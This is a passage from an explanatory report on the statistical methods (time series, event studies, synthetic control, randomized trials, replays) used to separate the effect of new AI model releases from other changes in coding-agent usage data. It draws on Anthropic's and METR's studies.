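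Here, each project chose when to adopt the tool. If developers start using an agent because they have a big release next month, their output would have risen anyway. Matching projects on past activity can't correct for a plan that hasn't yet affected that activity. A company's staged rollout usually reduces this problem because users don't set the date, although the company may still start with users it expects to benefit.

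The measured effect also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The estimated increase in commits (saved sets of code changes) was 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. The corresponding increase in the number of projects was only 50%. More autonomous tools also tended to arrive with newer models, so the interfaces alone can't account for the growth from 40% to 180%.

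## Model release dates and what they can show

Model release dates are public, so they are an obvious place to look for a model's effect. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests comparing the code changes that agents made while an older model was available with those made after an update. If the new model has an effect, measurements of these code changes should shift when it comes out.

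In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code got longer smoothly across model releases. It reasoned that if autonomy depended only on capability, turn length should have jumped at each launch, so better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic also took the smooth rise as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang".

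Better models almost certainly weren't the only cause, because the product and its usage limits changed in the same months. But the smooth line is weak evidence that other causes contributed, since a sudden gain in capability can also produce a smooth line.

### How a sudden gain can look gradual

Suppose a new model lengthens runs by 40% as soon as someone switches to it, and another ten percent of users switch each week. If runs averaged ten minutes before the release, the average after w weeks is

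10 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.1w)

The average starts at 10 minutes and rises by 4% of that each week, reaching 10.4 minutes after one week, 12 after five and 14 after ten. It never jumps, even though the model improved overnight and nothing else changed.

Anthropic's chart shows the 99.9th percentile rather than an average, but the result is similar. With the Pareto exponent of 2 used earlier, and turns spread evenly across users, the percentile would rise by 4.7% in the first week and by 3.5% of its starting value in the tenth. It would jump only if the people with the longest turns all switched at once, which is possible because enthusiasts tend to try new models early.

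Slow growth in trust can also make a single jump in capability look like months of gradual growth, even if everyone switches to the new model on the first day. Users may start with their usual ten-minute jobs and give the model slightly longer ones each time it does well. They may also wait to see what their colleagues do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* found that first use of these agents at Microsoft spread mainly through social networks.

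The seven-day rolling average smooths the line further, so an overnight jump of seven minutes appears as a rise of one minute a day for a week.

### What a smooth line rules out

A smooth line rules out a large, sudden increase in turn duration. Claude Code's 99.9th percentile turn duration rose by about 20 minutes in 14 weeks, or 1.4 minutes a week. If it rose steadily, it was at about 36 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out in late November. An immediate 40% increase would have added 14 minutes, making the rolling average climb more than ten times as fast as usual for a week, which would be obvious on a chart. An immediate 5% increase would have added less than two minutes, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

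Even a big jump in capability might not lengthen turns. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model at its highest effort setting beat Sonnet 4.5 on a standard coding benchmark while generating 48% fewer tokens. Suppose a turn consists of 30 minutes of generating text and ten minutes of waiting for tests. With 48% fewer tokens at the same speed, it would take about 26 minutes. Turn length could then stay flat even if users gave the agent jobs almost twice as big.

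Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said in January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, when many much harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with the smooth line.

### Does unused autonomy need a smooth line?

The claim that models have unused autonomy requires evidence that people could have given the same model more freedom and still got good results. Growth in turn length between releases can provide some of that evidence, even if turn length also jumps at releases. Anthropic released no new model between November 24 and February 5, yet the longest turns kept getting longer until early January. If the same people were using the same model for the same kinds of work, the model could presumably have worked for just as long in November.

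The published series doesn't show that those conditions held. In the ten-week example, the average rises smoothly even though everyone who switches uses all the autonomy the new model allows from the first day. Anthropic could test this explanation by charting Opus 4.5 turns only for people who adopted the model in its first week. It would also need success rates for the longest turns, since a 45-minute turn that ends in failure isn't evidence that the model can handle the extra autonomy.

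Anthropic also cites internal data from August to December 2025. It released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in those months, so the data shows autonomy and capability rising together, but doesn't show that capability was ahead of autonomy.

Later time horizons don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, but that figure measures how long the tasks take humans. Access to the model was also by invitation, so most Claude Code users could not choose whether to use its autonomy. A direct test would be to give one model longer unsupervised jobs and check the results.

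### Releases from September 2025 to February 2026

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, its developer release notes and its launch announcements. They leave out most of the smaller Claude Code changes listed earlier.

| Date | New model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, the new default in Claude Code | Checkpoints for undoing the agent's edits, a new terminal interface and an extension for the code editor VS Code |
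| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 becomes the default in Claude's browser extension |
| October 16, 2025 | None | Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions for specialized tasks |
| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Lower Opus price, no separate Opus caps, higher limits on some plans, a better Plan Mode and Claude Code in the desktop app |
| December 18, 2025 | None | The browser extension opens to all paid plans and connects to Claude Code |
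| January 12, 2026 | None | Preview of Cowork for Max subscribers |
| January 16, 2026 | None | Claude Code comes with every standard Team seat, Cowork reaches Pro subscribers, and Opus 4 and 4.1 leave Claude Code |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Agent teams in Claude Code, and adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide when to reason at length |
| February 7, 2026 | None | Preview of fast mode for Opus 4.6 |
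| February 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Several developer tools leave beta |

Very few of these releases tested whether a new model would interrupt the smooth trend. Anthropic's chart begins in late September, so it contains almost no data from before Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that roughly matched the older Sonnet 4 at coding, so there was little reason to expect it to lengthen the longest turns. Opus 4.6 came out after those turns had begun to shorten. The argument therefore rests mainly on the launch of Opus 4.5.

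The table also lists an event that may newly explain the decline that began in mid-January. On January 16, Anthropic gave Claude Code to everyone with a standard Team seat, many of whom had presumably never used it. That date fits the start of the decline better than the end of the holidays does, and it supports Anthropic's hypothesis that new users changed the mix of sessions. Anthropic could check this by excluding the Team accounts that gained access that day.

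Opus 4.6 affects a different dataset, the Economic Index's February sample, which began on the day the model came out. Without data from before the launch, the sample can't show whether people were using Opus normally or just trying the new version. The previous sample came from just before Opus 4.5. By the February sample, Anthropic had released two more Opus models and cut the price, so a change in how people used Opus could have several causes.

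### Jumps at launch

The opposite mistake is to credit a new model with every change in usage on its release day. If the longest turns had become much longer on November 24, Opus 4.5's quality would have been only one possible reason. Anthropic also removed the Opus caps that day, which would have let heavy users run the model for longer even if it were no better than its predecessor.

Sonnet 4.5 poses a similar problem because Anthropic released checkpoints for Claude Code on the same day. *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025) presents checkpoints as a way to attempt more ambitious tasks, since users can always return to an earlier version of their code. Checkpoints could lengthen turns with any model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the price stayed the same, but it also introduces agent teams, which let several agents work on a task in parallel.

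Publicity around a release can also affect usage. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked the adoption of coding agents in 26,883 software projects. Adoption sped up around mid-May 2025, when several companies released agents, and the study suggests that the launches made the whole category more popular. A company could therefore gain users from a competitor's launch, though it could also lose them. Launches often come close together. Willison (2025) notes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3 both came out in the week before Claude Opus 4.5.

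A model launch can change the unit of measurement. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, splits the same text into about 30% more tokens. A chart of tokens per request would rise as people switched to it, even if they asked for the same work and got the same answers.

People who keep using the old model can help separate these influences, because they get the new features and limits too. Suppose their average run rises from 10 to 11 minutes after a launch, while the average for people who switch rises from 10 to 13. If the other changes affected both groups equally, they account for one minute of the switchers' three-minute increase, and the new model accounts for the rest.

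These problems also affect studies of demand. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports that better models led to more AI use at 500 companies using Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released during those months, but there was also a large cut in the price of Opus.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a release with what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. The usual equation is

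Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ + eₜ

Here t₀ is the release date, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The trend before the release is b, the immediate jump is c, the change in trend is d, and the remaining error is eₜ.

In the ten-week example, c is zero and d is 0.4 minutes a week, so an analyst who looks only for a jump, without estimating d, would miss the effect. But the equation can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that began in the same week, such as an advertising campaign. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the release, which is hard to defend when releases are frequent.

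Suppose a second model comes out in week eight, matching the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The average run is 13.2 minutes by then and still rising by 0.4 minutes a week as people switch to the first model. Ten weeks later, the extrapolated trend reaches 17.2 minutes. If the actual average is also 17.2, the equation gives the second model an effect of zero. But the first model alone could not have raised the average above 14 minutes, so the second added 3.2. If people switch to each model gradually, the average could therefore rise in a straight line across releases even if gains in capability caused the entire increase.

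Adding a second date can also reverse the result for the first. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) applied the method to new packages (shared software components) in several programming languages. With one break in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, growth in new packages for the language Rust seemed to speed up by 15.6 percentage points a year, although this wasn't statistically significant. When the study added a second break in February 2025, as coding agents were starting to spread, growth slowed by 21.9 points after the first date and sped up by 121.6 after the second.

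The same estimates show a 24% drop in new Rust packages in February 2025, when their growth supposedly began to speed up. Such a drop can appear when growth actually speeds up after the chosen date, because a straight line fitted to the data from that date onward starts too low. The study therefore tried nearby dates, and it warns that the best-fitting date isn't necessarily the date of the cause.

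### Event studies

An event study estimates a separate effect for each week before and after somebody gets the new model:

Yᵢₜ = cᵢ + αₜ + Σ_k β_k Dᵏᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

The term Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if time t is k weeks after user or group i gets the model, with negative k for weeks before. The analyst leaves out the week just before the event, so each β_k measures the difference from that week. The terms cᵢ and αₜ mean the same as in the regression for staged rollouts.

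If runs were already getting longer three weeks before people switched, something other than the model was probably responsible. After the switch, β_k should start high and then shrink if people use a tool more only because it is new. In Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents, engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted for all four months of the study, so novelty is a poor explanation for it.

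Event studies need some people to get the model later than others, or not at all. If everyone gets it on the same day, αₜ absorbs its effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) therefore compared developers at one company who used AI with colleagues who didn't, and estimated how much more the AI users gained after Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The paper notes that this comparison can't detect effects that reached both groups, for example if AI users fixed problems for everyone.

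Frequent releases make it hard to attribute an effect to one model. An event study that follows people for 12 weeks after the release of Sonnet 4.5 also covers the first four weeks of Opus 4.5. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* starts counting in the first full month after each launch, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 begins in March 2026. Sonnet 4.6 was already out by then, so the estimate may include its effect too.

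### Regression discontinuity in time

Regression discontinuity in time looks only at the days close to a release. The analyst fits one curve to the days before it and another to the days after, and measures the gap between them at the release itself:

τ = Y(t₀⁺) − Y(t₀⁻)

Y(t₀⁻) is where the earlier curve ends, Y(t₀⁺) is where the later one begins, and τ is the estimated effect. The method assumes that everything else affecting the usage figure changes smoothly through the release date. A new feature or price introduced at the same time as the model breaks this assumption.

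The original version of the method compares people on either side of a cutoff, such as students who scored just above and just below the mark for a scholarship. Researchers can improve that comparison by finding more students near the cutoff. When the cutoff is a release date, adding a million users still leaves only one first day after the release, and an outage that day affects every user.

The release of Opus 4.5, for example, has few comparable days around it. It came out on a Monday, so a weekend falls in the three days before it but not in the three days after. Comparing full weeks balances the weekends, but the week after includes Thanksgiving and the week before includes the launches of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3. A wider window would include more ordinary days but also give slower changes more time to affect the result.

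The method also measures only the immediate effect. In the ten-week example, τ would be zero at the release, even though the model eventually lengthens the average run by four minutes.

A before-and-after comparison needs a release date that people didn't plan around. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers train, uses ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. It says that later models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, extended what AI could do but didn't cause a comparably sharp rise in adoption. The comparison is therefore more convincing for ChatGPT's launch than for the frequent model updates of 2025 and 2026.

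### When Fable 5 disappeared

A model's sudden withdrawal can be more informative than its launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1.

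If Fable 5 made runs longer, they should have become shorter when an order made the model unavailable on June 12 and longer again when it returned on July 1. Neither Anthropic nor its users chose the first date, and the order took effect immediately, so people had no time to rush to finish their work beforehand. Growing trust, or any other influence that changes run length in only one direction, couldn't easily produce both changes.

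Only three days of data precede the suspension, all from launch week. The data from after the model's return is even harder to interpret. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on June 30, the day before Fable 5 came back. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that subscribers were due to lose access within days unless they bought credits, and that Anthropic then extended the deadline to July 12. Willison (2026) writes that many people were losing sleep trying to make the most of the model before then. Long runs in early July may therefore reflect the deadline as much as the model's ability.

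### Synthetic control

Synthetic control builds a comparison group by combining several products, companies or countries that didn't get the new model. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003. The estimated effect at time t is

Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

Y₁ₜ is the figure for the product with the new model, and Yⱼₜ is the figure for comparison product j. The weights wⱼ can't be negative and must add up to one. The analyst chooses them so that the weighted combination of comparison products matches the first product as closely as possible before the release.

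For example, suppose that before a model release, 4% of turns in a coding agent last more than ten minutes, compared with 3% and 5% in two competing products. Weighting the competitors equally gives a matching average of 4%, although in practice the match should hold over many weeks. After the release, the first product's share is 6%, and the competitors' shares are 3.4% and 5.6%, which average 4.5%. The estimated effect of the release is therefore 1.5 percentage points.

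The 1.5-point estimate assumes that the release didn't affect the competitors. If the release drew away users with long jobs, it lowered the competitors' shares. Suppose those shares would have reached 3.8% and 6.2% without the release. Their average would then have been 5%, and the true effect would be one point.

Competitors' releases cause a similar problem. A product that got GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a week before Opus 4.5 came out can't serve as an unaffected comparison group. Countries where the new model is unavailable might be better comparisons, but Anthropic released Opus 4.5 through its apps, its API and all three major cloud platforms on the same day, so few obvious comparison groups remained.

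### Placebo dates

Analysts can check any of these methods by applying it to a date when no model came out. If it shows an effect there, its result for the real release deserves less trust. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used August 2025 as a placebo date. A simple before-and-after comparison of all developers showed effects at that date because AI use was already growing across the company. The study therefore relied on comparing AI users with non-users in the same month.

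Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent included a model release that served as a placebo. The agent's supplier publicly launched a new model on April 23, 2026, but the agent kept using an older one under a fixed name. The agent's average score changed by 0.02 standard deviations across that date, compared with 0.20 across an update to the agent eleven days earlier.

The placebo worked less well for serious failures, which rose by 4.0 percentage points across the supplier's launch, nearly as much as the 4.7 points across the real update, because the two comparisons shared some interviews. Zhang and Esposito couldn't use the supplier's two July launches because those came too close to another update.

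The largest increase in the agent's average score was 0.34 standard deviations, between the batches of May 21 and June 1. The company's log shows no production update in that interval. If the supplier had released a new model that week, anyone who assumed the agent was using it would have wrongly credited the model with the increase.

Testing many placebo dates is better than testing one. If 12 out of 100 ordinary dates have a jump at least as big as the one at launch, the launch jump isn't very unusual. But frequent releases leave few ordinary dates. Anthropic released five models in the 142 days from the release of Sonnet 4.5 through that of Sonnet 4.6, counting those two. Only 55 of those days are more than two weeks from any of the five releases, and 44 of the 55 fall between December 9 and January 21, around the holidays. Excluding days near competitors' releases would leave even fewer.

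### People who choose the new model

Comparing people who use the new model with people who use the old one avoids the problem of release dates, but people choose which model to use. In the February Economic Index sample, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks in Claude's chat product but only 12% of tutors' tasks. A comparison of Opus with other models would therefore partly compare programming with tutoring.

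Suppose users with big jobs run an agent for 20 minutes on average, while everyone else averages 10. A new model comes out, and only the users with big jobs switch. Their runs lengthen to 22 minutes. Anyone who compares the two models that week will find runs 120% longer with the new one, although switching lengthened those users' runs by only 10%.

A better approach is to compare all users before and after the model became available, whether or not they switched. The overall average rises from 12 minutes to 12.4. Dividing this 0.4-minute increase by one fifth, the share of users who switched, gives two minutes, the correct effect on those users. This works only if nothing else changed and the release didn't affect people who stayed with the old model. It also doesn't measure what the new model would do for people with smaller jobs.

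Retiring an old model forces its remaining users to switch on a date they didn't choose, as when Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code on January 16. But those users were unusual, because they had kept using the old models even though better ones had been available for weeks, and they still chose which model to switch to.

### Changes behind the same name

Release dates help only if the model stays the same between them. A company can change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. Until June 29, 2026, developers could ask for Opus 4.6 in fast mode. Anthropic then removed that option, and requests for it ran at normal speed instead of returning an error. In the earlier example, a turn that took 18 minutes in fast mode would have taken 30 again, even though neither the request nor the model's name had changed.

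When Anthropic removed fast mode for Opus 4.7 in July, by contrast, requests for fast mode returned an error. Those runs would have failed until the developer changed the request, so a log would show an interruption instead of longer turns.

The response for Opus 4.6 included a field showing the speed Anthropic actually used, so an analyst who saved that field could detect the change. Other changes may leave no trace, such as the possible silent update to the interviewing agent's model.

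Companies can reduce this uncertainty by recording the product version and the exact model version, speed and effort setting for each session. They can also run the same small set of tasks every day. If the results change on a day with no release, the cause is the model or the software around it, because the results don't depend on users or the tasks they bring.

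## Following the same people and assigning models at random

An analyst who follows the same people from one period to the next doesn't have to worry about a changing mix of users. Statisticians call this kind of data a *panel*. The simplest regression for it uses the same kind of fixed effects as the one for staged rollouts, here for users and periods:

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + eᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the usage figure for person i in period t, such as the average number of actions an agent takes per instruction. The term aᵢ absorbs the person's lasting traits, such as a cautious temperament, and λₜ absorbs whatever moves everyone's figure in that period. If the same N people appear in two periods, the estimated change is

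λ₂ − λ₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ₂ − Yᵢ₁)

Each person's aᵢ disappears in the subtraction.

Suppose a company has 100 employees in January, and their agents average 10 actions per instruction. By July those employees average 14, and 200 new employees average 26. The company-wide average has risen from 10 to 22, but the regression gives a rise of only four. The new employees don't affect that estimate because they have no January figure to compare with.

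Those four extra actions aren't necessarily due to a better model. Between January and July the original employees also gained experience, took on different work and got new product features, and λ₂ − λ₁ includes the effects of all these changes. A fixed effect absorbs only what stays the same about a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in one of 2025. Someone who moves from sales to engineering will use an agent very differently.

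### Anthropic's employees in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The analysis compares sessions rather than following a panel of employees, which Anthropic could easily build.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of consecutive tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
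| Messages from the user | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The first two rows partly measure the same thing. If Claude took the same total number of actions per transcript, a fall from 6.2 to 4.1 messages would make the average run between messages about 50% longer. The longest run more than doubled, so Claude was probably also doing more work per transcript.

Some of that extra work came from a change in tasks. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share that involved design or planning from 1% to 10%. Harder tasks normally need more human input, but the number of messages fell by a third. That is fairly good evidence that exercised autonomy rose inside the company, whatever the cause.

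Anthropic doesn't report whether the same employees appear in both months. Teams use Claude Code differently, so a change in the mix of teams could shift the averages. In August, 55% of the Pre-training team's transcripts were mainly about building features, while 49% of the Security team's were about understanding existing code. But growth in the Pre-training team's use can't plausibly explain the whole rise in feature-building, because its share of transcripts would have had to grow by about 40 percentage points even if nobody else built any features.

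Even a panel that followed the same people would not have separated the effect of new models from that of users' growing trust. Many employees told Anthropic that they had started with simple tasks and gradually delegated harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first and later for the daily commute.

In the second set of figures, which covers August to December 2025, the success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether Claude had succeeded in each session and sort the sessions into four levels of complexity, which determined which tasks counted as the hardest. If a session that goes smoothly looks easier afterwards, the model would move some successes out of the hardest category, which would understate the success rate.

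The two changes also describe different sets of sessions. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. If employees began asking Claude Code more quick questions, interventions per session would fall even if hard tasks needed as much help as before.

The two sets of figures also can't be combined into one series. For August 2025, the first set has 4.1 user messages per transcript, and the second has 5.4 interventions per session. An intervention is presumably a kind of message, so the studies must have used different counting methods or sampled different sessions.

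Anthropic doesn't say that it held the workforce constant, but a change in staff alone is unlikely to have doubled the success rate. Among Claude Code's customers, novices achieved verified success about half as often as more expert users. If the same ratio held for hard tasks at Anthropic, its users would have had to go from nearly all novices to almost none in four months to double the rate.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

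A later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), follows individual employees in one part. Its most quoted finding is that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, but that figure doesn't come from the part that follows individuals.

The ratio depends on how the hours are counted. Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, that the human hours are the number of employees times a 40-hour week. If employees worked 50 hours a week, the ratio would be 4.8. The agent hours include each parallel subagent's time separately, so five subagents that run for an hour count as five hours.

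These counting rules make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic's research departments had 19 hours of agent time per hour of human labor, while OpenAI's researchers had 3.1 in the same month. Anthropic's researchers may well use agents more, but a difference in counting could account for much of the gap.

The definition also matters for the trend within Anthropic. Agent hours first passed employee hours in March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, specifies that the March total included both autonomous and employee-directed agents, whereas the August ratio of six counts only employee-directed agents. The ratio for employee-directed agents alone must therefore have been below one shortly before the total passed employee hours in March, and their hours grew even faster than a rise from one to six suggests.

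Park also reports that engineers' commits per person rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The workforce also changed a lot, since the company tripled in size within a year and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and mid-2026. But the smaller share of juniors explains very little of the increase. Even if juniors had made no commits, the drop in their share would have raised the average by only 9%.

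To hold the workforce constant, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. They used the panel regression above with one more term:

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + βXᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Xᵢₜ becomes 1 in the first month that person i uses agents in at least five sessions. The coefficient β therefore measures how much an engineer's output changed after adopting agents, relative to the shared monthly pattern. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents.

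This supports the claim that agents raised output, but it doesn't measure how much better the models became. If a new model helps everyone in the same month, λₜ absorbs the gain. The study also acknowledges that engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to start a big coding project has good reason to adopt that month. Because people adopted at different times, the negative weights described earlier for staged rollouts can also bias β, although the 74 engineers who never adopted make this less likely.

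The additional code could also be of lower quality, so the study compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same directory. Engineers deleted or reverted both kinds equally often. This comparison controls for differences in skill between engineers, but they may still have given agents the safer changes.

Even good code is only part of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

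### Assigning people or sessions to models

Random assignment can separate the effect of a new model from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A company gives the new model to a random half of its users and leaves the rest with the old one. Both groups use the product over the same period, with the same features and prices, and with enough users they will have nearly the same mix of skills and jobs. The difference between their averages is then the effect of the model.

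Randomly assigning users to models measures the new model's total effect, because people can respond to the model they get. In the earlier example of an agent that gets 200 tasks a month, users with the better model brought harder work. In an experiment, both groups would have a 70% success rate, but the new model would complete 290 hours of work and the old model 200.

The company can instead assign a model to each session at random, without revealing which one is running. People then can't save their hard tasks for the better model, so both models get the same mix and their success rates can be compared like for like. With the old mix of tasks, the rates would be 70% and 80%.

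When a company randomly assigns each user to one model, half of them go without the better model, perhaps for months if trust grows slowly, and some may leave for a competitor. Assigning a model to each session instead requires less data because each user tries both models, but it makes the product inconsistent and gives people no chance to learn what either model can do. And if a user abandons a half-finished program and completes it in a new session with the other model, the log will record a success for the second model even though the first did part of the work.

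Randomization also solves the problem of launches that combine a new model with a new feature, provided the company assigns the two separately. Suppose it creates four equal groups and measures the share of turns that last more than ten minutes:

| | Old default setting | New default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 5% | 9% |

The model alone adds one point and the setting alone adds two, but together they add five. The other two points appear only when users have both, perhaps because the new model makes good use of the extra freedom. If the company had launched both on the same day for everyone, it would see a rise from 4% to 9% in its log but couldn't tell how much came from the model, the setting, or the combination.

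### A group kept on the old model

A company that doesn't want to delay a launch for half its users can keep a small random group, say 5%, on the old model and give everyone else the new one. The difference between the groups again measures the total effect, and the company can watch it grow as people get used to the new model.

A holdback group also helps explain changes in overall usage. Suppose the average turn lasted 10 minutes before the launch. Six months later, it lasts 15 minutes for most users and 12 in the holdback group. Two of the five extra minutes would have come anyway, through new features or growing experience, and the new model accounts for the other three.

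Small groups give poor estimates of extreme percentiles. If a product logs a million turns a week, a holdback group with 5% of them has 50,000, and only 50 of those lie above the 99.9th percentile. A few users with unusually long jobs could move that percentile. The company also has to keep running the old model and give the holdback group every new feature that works with it. Otherwise the comparison measures the effect of the whole update, not just the model. If dissatisfied users leave the holdback group, those who stay will no longer be comparable with everyone else.

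### Replaying saved tasks

In a replay, the company gives each model the same tasks from old sessions, in the same software and starting from the same files. No user has to work with an inferior model, and the company can repeat the test whenever a new one comes out. Replays compare models only on the kind of work people brought before, so they can't show what users would have attempted with the new model.

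Comparing two models on the same tasks requires a fresh run of both. Suppose the old model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The company collects 100 tasks that the old model failed and gives them to the new model, which completes 60. The old model would also complete about 60 on a second attempt, so the result doesn't show an improvement.

Replays work best when the user gave one instruction and then left the agent alone. They become less realistic in longer sessions, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model. Suppose a recorded message tells the agent to stop using a certain database. If the new model never used it, the message makes no sense, and the real user would have written something else. If each recorded reply has a 90% chance of still fitting, a session with ten replies has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying realistic to the end.

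An analyst can avoid this by scoring only the work before the user's second message, but that discards much of a long session. The analyst can also give each model the recorded conversation up to some point and compare only the next step. The new model then has to continue from the old model's work, including mistakes it might not have made. A third model could play the user, but real users may be less patient or less clear than the simulation.

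Replays also require storage and computing power, and they reduce privacy somewhat. The company must save the code, files and tool settings as they were when the session began, which many customers won't allow. It must use stand-ins for anything that has outside effects, so that a replayed agent doesn't send the same email twice.

### When one group affects the other

The experiments with real users assume that giving somebody the new model doesn't affect people who have the old one. This assumption often fails among colleagues. Suppose engineers finish 10 changes a week with the old model, and those given the new model finish 14. Colleagues who still have the old model start using some of the tools that the new model built, and they now finish 11. The experiment measures an effect of three changes a week, although the new model raised its users' output by four.

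A spillover can also make the effect look too large. If the extra changes overwhelm code reviewers, engineers with the old model may wait longer for reviews and finish only nine. The measured effect would then be five.

The usual solution is to assign whole companies, so that colleagues all have the same model. The price is less information per user, because people at one company resemble each other. If each company has m users and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n users provide about as much information as

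n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 users, 200 per company and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to about 913. Assigning companies also doesn't help if the new model uses so much computing power that the old one slows down for everybody.

### METR's trials with developers

METR has run the best-known randomized trials of AI coding tools. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

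IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. In August of the same year, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. They were different people using a different tool, so their estimate may be right, but the trial gives good reason not to rely on it. METR (2026) later judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence about risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

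METR's second trial, in which many developers held back tasks, began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Only ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The estimated reduction in completion times was 18% for those ten (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Better models could explain it, but so could the returning developers' greater experience with AI, their newer tools, or the absence of six of the original 16 developers from the second result. Each trial compares using AI with not using it, so neither isolates the effect of a new model.

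Recruitment had also become difficult because more developers turned the trial down to avoid doing half their work without AI. METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI, though its cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Those who refused probably expected the largest benefits, so the trial likely understates the average speed-up.

Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long either task took. Some also produced different work when they had AI, such as more tests or documentation, so a task that took as long as it would have without AI might have had a better result.

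METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept either condition. METR's transcript study didn't require anyone to give up AI, but it produced only a soft upper bound on time savings.

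METR's later experiment compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Participants did not have to work without AI and could not withhold tasks, and the difference between the groups came from the model. This design suits the like-for-like question much better than those of the earlier trials. But it requires up to eight hours of work from each participant, and the 1.8-fold speed-up may not apply to other tasks.

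### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on a company's users or staff, but they can ask to see its internal data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the evidence as performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

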